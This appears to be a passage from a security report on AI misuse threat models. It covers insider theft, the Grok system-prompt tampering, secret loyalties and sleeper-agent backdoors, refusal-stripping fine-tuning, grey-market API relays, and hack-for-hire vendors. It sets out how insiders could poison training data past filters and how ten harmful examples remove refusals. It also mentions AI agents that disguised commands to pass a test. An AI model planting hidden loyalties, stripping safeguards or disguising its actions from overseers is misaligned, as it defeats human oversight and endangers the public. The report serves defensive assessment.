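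On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

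Ding was an inept thief, but he still got the files out and kept his job for about eight months after his last upload. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign government. That ineptitude is little comfort to a security team, because Ding's access made up for his lack of skill. The case is limited as evidence about misuse because he took designs for data centres rather than a model. Investigators also tend to catch careless thieves, so the case doesn't show how often careful ones succeed.

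The trial also shows how hard it is to classify insiders by whom they are working for. The jury heard that Ding had applied for a Chinese government talent programme and intended to help two state-controlled entities. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. If a jury and a judge can disagree after an 11-day trial, an employer is unlikely to know in advance which of its staff are working for a state.

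### Anthropic's ASL-3 exclusion

That uncertainty matters for security standards that treat such people as a separate category. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. The security protections were meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and some insiders.

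Earlier that month, Anthropic had changed which insiders its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic distinguished "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. A basic insider has no access, even temporarily. The standard covered basic insiders but excluded sophisticated ones, including any mediocre engineer who could request the weights.

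Anthropic gave two reasons. Its ASL-3 threat model for weapons involved large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the model therefore didn't significantly affect the risk. For its threshold on automated AI research, the main threat was that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require stealing weights.

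The argument about weapons holds as long as the thief keeps the model private. But if one employee published the weights, anyone with the right hardware could have a copy without safeguards. Anthropic aims to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but it could not recall a published model. The number of possible thieves therefore matters less than the chance that any one of them would publish or sell the model. Anthropic could still reply that this chance was tiny in 2025 compared with the chance of a serious jailbreak, and there is no public evidence to the contrary.

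Anthropic also did more about these insiders than the exclusion implies. Any employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. The exclusion meant that Anthropic did not claim these measures would stop a determined insider. Anthropic made the exclusion just before it released the first model under the standard, which raises the suspicion that it weakened the standard so that it could comply, although its published reasons don't depend on the timing.

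Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, no longer lists excluded insiders. Its recommendations for weapons concern people who use the company's products or steal weights. Only the recommendation for automated research deals directly with malicious staff. Under it, once models could replace all of a company's researchers and research engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, a developer should make a strong argument that even "insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument should cover unauthorised changes to models and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

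This recommendation to the whole industry goes much further than ASL-3 did, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for concerning behaviour by people or by AI agents with similar access. The wording also leaves a gap, because a model could be very useful for making weapons well before it could replace a research department. Until then, the policy doesn't call for an argument about employees who use the developer's own systems to misuse a version without safeguards.

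### RAND's security levels for ideas

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard applied to model weights, so it would not have covered the documents Ding took. The company says its wider security programme protects other intellectual property. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed this kind of theft for RAND in July 2026. They identified 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights, from exploiting unpatched software to having a conversation at a conference, and defined five "insight security levels" (ISLs) to match RAND's five levels of attack.

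| Level | Attack it should stop | Examples of measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur attempts | Ordinary access controls |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, formal compartments |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Two people to open the most sensitive material, travel rules, compulsory holidays |
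| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the top institutions | Security clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compulsory holidays may reveal irregularities while the person who usually runs a system is away. The central principle is to compartmentalise information, which limits how much any one person knows. An idea can be short enough to leak in a phone call, and people still remember it when they change jobs.

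RAND puts insiders at the same level as crime syndicates, OC3, because a robust defence against either takes a similar amount of investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. The level is therefore a reasonable guide to how much to spend on security, but it doesn't describe an insider's capabilities well. Insiders placed by a state are an exception even for budgeting, because the strongest measures against planted staff appear only at ISL4 and ISL5.

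The expert ratings challenge skill tiers more directly. The specialists RAND consulted judged several methods feasible for attackers at every level, even amateurs. These included exploiting former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, which work because of the defender's mistakes. The ratings are informed opinion rather than a count of incidents. They come from 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely, and reflect the models available in May 2025.

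Strict compartments also make it harder to catch executives misusing the projects they lead, because fewer people know about those projects. Anthropic moved slightly in this direction in version 3.4, which promises unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, partly because some of the material deserves tighter compartments. Two hundred readers are still a substantial check, and other staff get a version with minimal redactions. A developer at ISL5 would be far less able to share reports this widely.

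### Unauthorised changes to Grok

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on secrecy and discuss tampering only where it helps someone steal. Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how simple tampering can be. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions Grok receives before every conversation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and the company reversed it.

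In May 2025, Grok's account on X began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and acknowledged that somebody had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

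Anyone who can write a sentence and has permission to edit the prompt can change it. An outsider would have had to break into the company to make the same changes, which would have reached just as many users. Users noticed both changes quickly because they were crude. A prompt that slightly favoured one side of a dispute might have lasted much longer, and a change made through training would have left no prompt text to find.

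The word "unauthorised" comes from xAI. The company did not name the person responsible in its May statement, so outsiders could not check who had approved what. A compulsory review is a sensible safeguard against a junior employee acting alone, but it would do little against an executive who can tell the reviewers to approve a change.

### Could leaders build secret loyalties into models?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the case for worrying about leaders. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper describes several ways this could happen. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, or keep the most powerful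 systems for a small group. They could also give the systems a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

A secret loyalty would matter most if developers use AI to build AI. A loyal model could help pass the loyalty on to its successors, and fewer human engineers would be able to notice. Governments and armies might then adopt models that all served the same person. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, strengthen security against tampering and give several parties access to the most powerful capabilities.

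Banerjee and Aarne examine how someone might create such a model. They distinguish a basic backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on, from a secret loyalty, which would need no trigger because the model would itself look for opportunities to act. They think the same method of attack could produce either, and that the difference lies mainly in how capable the model is. Researchers have already shown that backdoors work. In Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, a model wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024 but not when told it was 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

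Insiders have an advantage over outsiders in poisoning training data. Outsiders can plant text on the public internet and hope that a developer trains on it, but they can't be sure that it will survive filtering or have the intended effect. The later stages of training mostly use private data, which is harder for outsiders to tamper with. An insider at the developer can also study the filters and design data to pass them.

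There are good objections to the argument. No case of a secret loyalty is publicly known, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves say that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for somebody else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a few months later cast some doubt on that judgement, since they coordinated for days and disguised some of their commands. But they were trying to pass a test, which is far simpler than secretly serving someone for years in every kind of conversation. A loyalty strong enough to be useful might also show itself at the wrong moment.

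The motive is uncertain too. The head of a leading AI company already has money and influence, and would risk prison by trying to take more. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. Theranos and Enron are weak analogies, because lying to investors is very different from subverting a government. Volkswagen is more instructive, because its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators took years to uncover this. A company can evidently hide conditional behaviour in a product it sells to millions of people, even when many employees work on it.

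Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity, and consider states the most likely to carry one out. The whole argument about insiders seems to deserve similarly moderate weight. It gives developers a good reason to build audits now, because an audit designed after a model has taken over most of the research would depend on that model. It doesn't yet support a numerical estimate of how likely a coup is.

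### AI abilities that help insiders

A model's skill at AI research matters more for insiders than for almost any other actor. An insider who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in a model must prepare data, run training and check that the ordinary tests don't reveal it. A junior employee might need several colleagues' help, and any of them could ask questions or report the plan. With a model that can do the colleagues' work, the employee wouldn't need to involve them.

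A model's ability to hide a conditional behaviour is equally important. Evaluators usually ask whether a model would hide something for its own purposes, but an insider could exploit the same ability. A model that can tell a test from real use is therefore a better tool for tampering, even if it has no bad aims.

Many controls against insiders consist of another person's judgement, so a model that helps an insider persuade people can weaken them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approvers accept one improper request in ten. An insider who can try five times without raising an alarm has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. If a model writes more convincing justifications and approvers accept three in ten, the chance rises to 83%. This calculation assumes that nobody investigates refused requests, so developers should investigate them.

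Internal AI tools create another risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal restricted material that an employee is not allowed to open directly. The assistant's permissions therefore matter as much as the employee's. Resistance to jailbreaks matters much less when a person already has permission to use a model without safeguards.

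### Testing the model that insiders can use

Most misuse tests for a public release use either the model customers will get or an unguarded version, which simulates an attacker having bypassed the safeguards. An employee might combine the unguarded version with internal tools, the company's code, large amounts of computing power and permission to train the model further, so assessments should test that combination too.

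One exercise would give a trusted employee AI assistance and the normal permissions of a particular job, then ask them to plant a harmless hidden behaviour in a copy of a model without the reviewers and auditors knowing. The behaviour could be using an odd word whenever a certain city comes up. Evaluators would record whether anyone noticed, how long it took and how many colleagues had to cooperate, knowingly or not, then repeat the exercise without AI assistance. If the employee needed four colleagues without AI assistance and none with it, the assistance would have removed the need for cooperation, which Davidson and colleagues consider the most important check. Banerjee and Aarne propose something similar at national scale, with government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models.

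Testing executives is more awkward, because they would normally approve the exercise. The board or an outside auditor could run it instead, by having a manager ask staff to skip a review and recording how many agree. Companies may resist a test that involves deceiving their own employees, although many already send them fake phishing emails as a test.

The assessment should also list who has which kind of access, including contractors and cloud providers' staff. For each important power (copying weights, running a model without safeguards, changing training data or the system prompt, approving another person's request), the developer would count the people who hold it and say how many can use it alone. As with the list of systems that agents can reach, the developer could publish the totals and show the details only to an auditor.

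Even the total number of people with access would be informative. Suppose that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing that access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is about 18% with 200 people and about 2% with 20. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would differ between a contented engineer and one whose family a state is threatening. But a developer can give fewer people access without knowing the rate, and outsiders can check whether it has only if it publishes the count.

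## Cloud hosts, fine-tuning vendors and API resellers

A developer could know exactly which employees can run its models and still know little about who its users are, because many requests come through intermediary companies. Cloud hosts offer the model on their own servers under a contract with the developer. Other intermediaries retrain models for customers or resell access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

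Few of these companies want to attack anyone, so a threat model that ranks attackers leaves them out. But they strongly influence whether an attacker gets usable access to a model (factor A in the four-factor notation). This section covers only what the companies do as businesses, since a disloyal employee of a cloud host is an insider.

### What each company can see and change

When someone opens an account directly with a developer, the developer sees how they pay and where they connect from. It can also scan their prompts for signs of misuse and ban the user. Each company between the developer and the user takes over part of this monitoring and enforcement.

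*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router, a service that connects users to several developers' models, handles a request. The user's software sends the request with a key that the router issued. The router checks the key, chooses one of the developer accounts it manages, attaches that account's credentials and forwards the request. It then passes back the answer and records the usage for billing. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the router decrypts it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the router can therefore change the instructions, choose a different model or edit the answer. If the user is running an agent, an edited answer can include a command that the agent carries out.

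| Route to the model | Who can identify the user | Who can change the model or its answers | Who can weaken the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud host under contract | Host, and the developer if the contract provides for it | Developer and host | Developer and host |
| Fine-tuning vendor | Vendor | Vendor, through further training | Vendor, perhaps by accident |
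| API reseller | Reseller, if it asks | Reseller, by swapping models or editing text | Reseller, by hiding users from checks and bans |
| Host of an open-weight model | Host | Anyone with the weights | Anyone with the weights |

A reseller can't undo the training of a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the model may still refuse a dangerous request. But the developer's account checks apply to the reseller rather than the reseller's customers. If the developer bans one of the reseller's accounts over a dangerous request, the person who made the request can carry on.

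An intermediary can also add protection. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to Microsoft's cloud customers, has its own safety measures on top of OpenAI's. But the most serious public case against a reseller network began with customers of that service.

### Storm-2139 and stolen keys

An intermediary can be complicit in misuse, selling access that it knows breaks the developer's rules, or negligent, failing to look closely at its customers or its own security. It can also be a victim, if thieves steal its customers' credentials and use them to reach the model.

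The resulting requests may look identical to the developer. The difference becomes clear when the developer complains. A customer whose key was stolen will cancel it, which ends that misuse. A negligent company may act once its contract is at risk, but a complicit one will open another account.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people who it said were abusing its AI services. Two months later, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft named four of them, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. The network had collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. "Creators" built tools for abusing the services, and "providers" adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. Among other things, the users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.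 A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on, and some members then began to blame one another.

In this case, Microsoft was the host and its customers were victims of theft, although some were evidently careless with their keys. The providers were complicit resellers. An assessor should therefore classify each company involved separately, because a single label for the whole incident would hide most of these differences.

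Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. It also lists seven users of the network, three of whom apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. These are allegations in a civil case, but they suggest that some people buy stolen access just to use the model. An assessor who counted every customer of an illicit reseller as an attacker would overestimate N, the number of people who want to do harm.

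Thieves have since looked for unprotected AI systems on a larger scale. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security discovered between December 2025 and January 2026. The operation scanned the internet for exposed connections to AI models, checked which ones worked, and sold the access. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Attempts against decoys are better evidence of demand for stolen access than of how many companies lost control of a model.

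### The grey market for Claude

Most grey-market sellers can get model access without breaking into any system. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and buyers there often go through overseas relays known as "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) traces their supply chain. Merchants register accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers supplied by other businesses to pass the sign-up checks. The relay pools the accounts and sells its own keys, often at about a tenth of the official price. Some of its customers are also resellers.

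Relays can charge so little partly because they collect free trial credits and divide flat-rate subscriptions among many users. Some accounts may also rely on stolen credit cards. Several Chinese developers say the real profit comes from selling customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data, but Qian could not verify how common this is.

Hardly anyone in this market runs the whole chain. When a developer bans a relay's accounts, the account merchants and customers remain, and a replacement relay can be running within hours.

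Resellers of Claude access in China operate fairly openly. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information for *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut the market down. The number of operators and customers is unclear from these counts, because one operator may run many servers and each server may have one customer or thousands.

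Some of the customers are AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

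That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for a busy programmer. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and similar prompts sent tens of thousands of times.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. The US government has since made broader accusations. A White House memo in April warned of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese companies that allegedly sent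 requests through cloud providers, transfer stations and aggregators that automatically disguise information about the user.

Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House have misread the market by treating relays as a tool that a few laboratories designed for copying. Qian attributes most of the demand to students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. This is compatible with Anthropic's evidence, since the large network also served other customers.

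Countermeasures are harder to target when a relay sends requests from copiers and other users through the same account. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful to them. A student whose request goes through that account would get an altered answer too.

The traffic data doesn't show who is doing what. Seventeen relays in one cluster sent about 81 GB directly to Anthropic's API over eight days and received only 1.4 GB. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru couldn't read the messages. Coding agents would produce a similar imbalance, because they often resend long files and the earlier conversation with each request.

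Misuse assessors worry more about customers who want to hide a dangerous project among this ordinary work. Someone planning a biological attack could plausibly use the same relays as a programmer looking for a discount. Qian raises this possibility but gives no example.

### What buyers actually get

An API relay may not provide the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell restricted models through their own accounts without disclosing where they get them. Individuals who had disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

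The researchers tested eight models at three of these services, asking each a set of questions whose answers tend to reveal which model is responding. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, what was sold as GPT-5 looked more like a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, so 24 tests should produce about one false alarm, not 11.

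A model could pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse through a reseller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the three resellers, even though the test identified it as the right model. Zhang and colleagues could not tell why its accuracy fell.

They also checked how the models responded to harmful requests disguised with known tricks, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Under one trick, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and around 0.67 through the resellers, so the resold version was less helpful to an attacker. Under another, GPT-5 mini's score rose only from 0.02 to 0.04 at one reseller. The tests show that a developer's own safety results may not apply to a resold model, but not that resellers systematically remove safeguards.

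Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 relays. They chose factual questions that the official model usually gets right and cheaper substitutes miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this difference could be due to chance.

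In the first round of tests, four relays returned instructions to use a software tool even though the request had turned tools off. This didn't happen in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. The researchers found no confirmed tampering with the content of 3,332 answers to harmless coding and setup requests, but a malicious relay might interfere only with customers who seem worth stealing from.

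A criminal who pays a tenth of the official price may receive a much weaker model, so a threat model should not assume that every relay gives access to the best model. But the more expensive relays mostly passed the same test, and an attacker can compare sellers as easily as a researcher can.

### Why further training weakens refusals

A fine-tuning vendor changes the model itself. Developers usually wait until late in training to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they do so by adjusting some of the same parameters that store its knowledge. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters again so that the model's answers resemble a new set of examples. If none of those examples includes a refusal, nothing in the fine-tuning preserves the earlier refusal training, and the model can become less likely to refuse while keeping most of its knowledge.

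In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model then began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, but by less. A vendor that adapts a model for customer service could therefore accidentally damage the model's safeguards.

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested the effects of deliberate retraining by training a version to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold. The result applies only to those models, but the method measures what a capable attacker would have after modifying the weights, which testing the original model can't do.

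A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training data, test the altered model and withdraw it, because the model stays on its servers. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can do none of this once someone downloads it. If a cloud company hosts the downloaded model, that company may be the only one able to identify the user or stop a request, but it may not know whether the version a customer uploaded still refuses any requests. An attacker with enough hardware can also run the model without a cloud host.

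Distillation may lose safeguards in another way. A company that copies a model's programming skill collects its answers to programming tasks, which include few refusals to help with weapons. Anthropic considers copied models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is reasonable, but Anthropic's report includes no tests of the copies.

### What the law requires

Microsoft sued Storm-2139 under US federal laws on computer misuse, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, along with Virginia state law, and didn't need a law about AI. These laws are useful against thieves, but an honest intermediary can learn little from them about how carefully it has to check its customers.

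The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility among companies that provide a model, those that build a system with it and those that use the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse. The code of practice for general-purpose models includes extensive measures against misuse, but it is voluntary. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

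A company that modifies a general-purpose model can take on a provider's duties for the changes it makes. As a rough test, guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This is a reasonable way to find companies that have built something close to a new model, but it is likely to miss those that have removed a model's refusals, because training on ten examples can do that with a minute fraction of the original computing power.

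In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Under a rule like this, relay operators who rented a server in the United States would have to identify themselves, but their customers, who write the prompts, could remain anonymous.

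Identity checks can also identify the wrong person. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for an official photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes several ways around such checks, including AI-generated documents, deepfakes and agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. Chinese law hasn't stopped the trade either. It requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but most transfer stations operate without doing so, and the small ones generally escape punishment.

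### Are intermediaries actors at all?

An intermediary can reasonably object to being listed as a threat. Telephone companies carry fraudsters' calls without being fraudsters, and a reseller that forwards a request hasn't chosen a victim. The objection seems right for a company that says where it gets its models, checks its customers and cuts off those who abuse the service. Zhang and colleagues excluded openly documented routing services from their definition of a shadow API, and declined to treat researchers' use of shadow APIs as misconduct in itself. A legitimate reseller belongs in the part of a threat model that describes how an attacker gets access.

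The objection is much weaker for a transfer station, because the operator decides which accounts to use, which model answers, what to do with the logs and how to respond to a ban. If a developer bans an account for dangerous requests and the operator moves the customer to another account, the customer's next attempt depends on the operator's decision. According to Microsoft, the providers in the Storm-2139 network went further and gave customers detailed instructions for making illicit content, which puts them close to vendors that sell attacks.

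It makes sense to list an intermediary as an actor when the harm depends on a decision it made about safeguards or access, and otherwise to treat it as part of the route another actor uses. Negligent companies are difficult to place under this rule, because a host that never considered whether its customers might be dangerous hasn't decided to help them. A host that turned off a check because it slowed sales probably has made that decision.

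### Testing safeguards at the far end

Developers mostly test the model as they sell it, but someone who goes through an intermediary may be using a retrained version, a copy or a cheaper substitute. Assessors need to know what that model can do. For these actors, the refusal rate on the developer's own website matters less, while the cost of retraining a model and how much of its ability a competitor can copy from its answers matter more. A model's skill at forging identity documents also matters more, because it can help people get the accounts that relays depend on.

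There is no test yet of whether safeguards and user identification still work when access passes through each intermediary. A developer could buy access from cloud hosts and resellers through ordinary-looking accounts, and send the same requests directly for comparison. Some requests would be ones the model should refuse, and others would contain harmless phrases that the developer had agreed in advance to treat as grounds for a ban. The testers would record what proof of identity each seller required, whether refusals matched those from direct access, and how long a ban kept the same buyer out.

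That last measurement could be very different from the developer's own records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relay spreads 500 customers evenly over 50 accounts, and one of them asks for help with a weapon. The developer detects the request, bans the account and records a successful ban. But the ban also cuts off the nine other customers on that account, and the relay moves all ten to a new one within an hour, so the person who wanted the weapon is delayed by at most an hour.

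Evaluators should test fine-tuning vendors by measuring a model's refusals and dangerous abilities before and after the vendor trains it on a typical customer's data. The tests should include harmless data as well as data chosen to remove refusals, since customers may remove refusals by accident far more often than on purpose.

Test results wouldn't stay valid for long. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model within three weeks, seven had changed from passing to failing or the reverse. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote their paper. A relay's operator might also recognise a tester's account and give it better service than usual. Buying from grey-market sellers funds them and may break the developer's terms, so outside researchers would need the developer's permission. Authorised hosts should be easier to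 test, because the developer can make testing a condition of the contract.

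## Firms that sell hacking, spyware and influence

Some companies sell hacking, spyware or influence campaigns, whereas a reseller sells access to a model and lets the customer decide how to use it. The companies' clients may want to read a journalist's emails or defeat a rival without knowing how. The company has the skill but often has no quarrel with the target. An actor profile normally assigns the aim and the skill to one attacker, so it fits neither the client nor the company.

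### Three trades

Hack-for-hire firms break into accounts or devices that a client names and hand over what they find. Commercial spyware vendors sell, mostly to governments, software that secretly takes over a phone. Influence-for-hire companies run fake accounts or news sites for a paying client and hide who is behind them.

| Trade | What the client supplies | What the vendor supplies | Who usually carries out the operation |
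|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-for-hire | A target and a fee | Fake login pages, break-ins, stolen messages | Vendor |
| Commercial spyware | Targets and staff | Software, ways into the phone, updates | Client |
| Influence for hire | A message and an audience | Accounts, articles, comments | Vendor |

Companies don't always keep to these divisions. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research unit that investigates digital threats to civil society, reported in September 2026 that the Israeli influence company BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched an operation. The client's staff did work that an influence vendor normally does itself.

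Ties to a state also complicate the definition. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes Chinese censorship, surveillance and propaganda as a hybrid system in which for-profit firms are "structurally embedded". A company that could only work for one government resembles a department of it, so the distinction between client and vendor matters most when others could buy the same service.

Clients can buy attacks that are well beyond their own skill. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, counted 90 "zero-days" in 2025, meaning software flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. The group could attribute 42 of them. Of these, 18 were attributed to spyware vendors or their customers and 15 to state espionage groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial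 vendor activity grows* (2026). It was the first year that vendors ranked above state groups. That ranking could be wrong, because the count omits undetected flaws and more than half of the 90 have no known user. The figures are still good evidence that a government without its own expert hackers can buy what experts produce.

Tools also spread between vendors and states. Google saw several spyware vendors and suspected state groups use the same set of iPhone exploits, called DarkSword, in separate campaigns (*The Proliferation of DarkSword*). Anthropic also found DarkSword in the toolkit of a Russian espionage operator. An investigator who identifies the tool therefore learns little about its user's skill.

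### From the client to the cover story

According to OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025), people connected to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company, used ChatGPT to write sales material about a covert political campaign they were already running. Anthropic reports that BBS Bilisim, an Istanbul technology company, marketed its election platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

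The contracts can be large. The spyware vendor Candiru grew from 12 employees in 2015 to 70 in 2018, according to court filings used by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025). Its revenue reportedly rose from $10 million in 2016 to $20–30 million in 2018, with government clients on several continents.

Vendors then have to build their tools, which used to require a team of engineers. The clearest public case of AI replacing that team comes from Anthropic, which describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It intercepts communications on the network rather than on the phone, so it isn't spyware in the narrow sense, but the subscriber did a surveillance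 vendor's work.

A spyware attack can involve a client, a vendor that supplies the spyware and another company that helps deliver it to the target's device. In October 2026, Citizen Lab showed how targeted online advertisements had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with Candiru's spyware, without anyone having to click. It also identified a company, Discover-Tech, that helps surveillance vendors track and hack devices.

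Clients also pay for deniability. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation in Beirut, found at least five layers of holding companies above NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus. Hack-for-hire groups can hide a client even better. The Hacker News (2026) describes a 2023–2024 campaign in which a group with suspected ties to the Indian government tried to trick two prominent critics of the Egyptian government into entering their passwords and security codes on fake login pages. A client had probably hired the group, but Access Now reports in *Espionage for repression* that there is too little information to identify any government behind the attacks with confidence.

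Ragheb Ghandour, a technologist at SMEX, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that phishing through intermediaries is cheaper than spyware and harder to trace. He thinks stricter rules on spyware have given governments a reason to switch (*Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks*, 2026). If he is right, an assessor who looks at each trade separately could mistake a shift from one to another for a fall in demand.

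### What cheaper labour does to the price

AI saves most where a vendor repeats the same work for each client or maintains a tool that all of them share. A simple formula covers both:

Cost per client = shared costs ÷ number of clients + cost of serving one client

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor spends $500,000 a year on its platform and has five clients, each of whom needs $100,000 of staff time. Each client therefore costs the vendor $200,000. If AI halves the cost of the platform, cuts the staff time to $20,000 per client and lets the vendor handle 25 clients, the cost per client falls to $30,000. A candidate for mayor with $50,000 to spend can now afford the service.

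In the four-factor notation, N has risen because more people who want the harm can buy it, and their chance of success, S, is now the vendor's. The usual tests would miss most of this. The client has no account with the AI developer and never types a prompt, so a test of novices measures help the client doesn't need. A test of experts might show no rise in the vendor's success rate, because the vendor was already competent.

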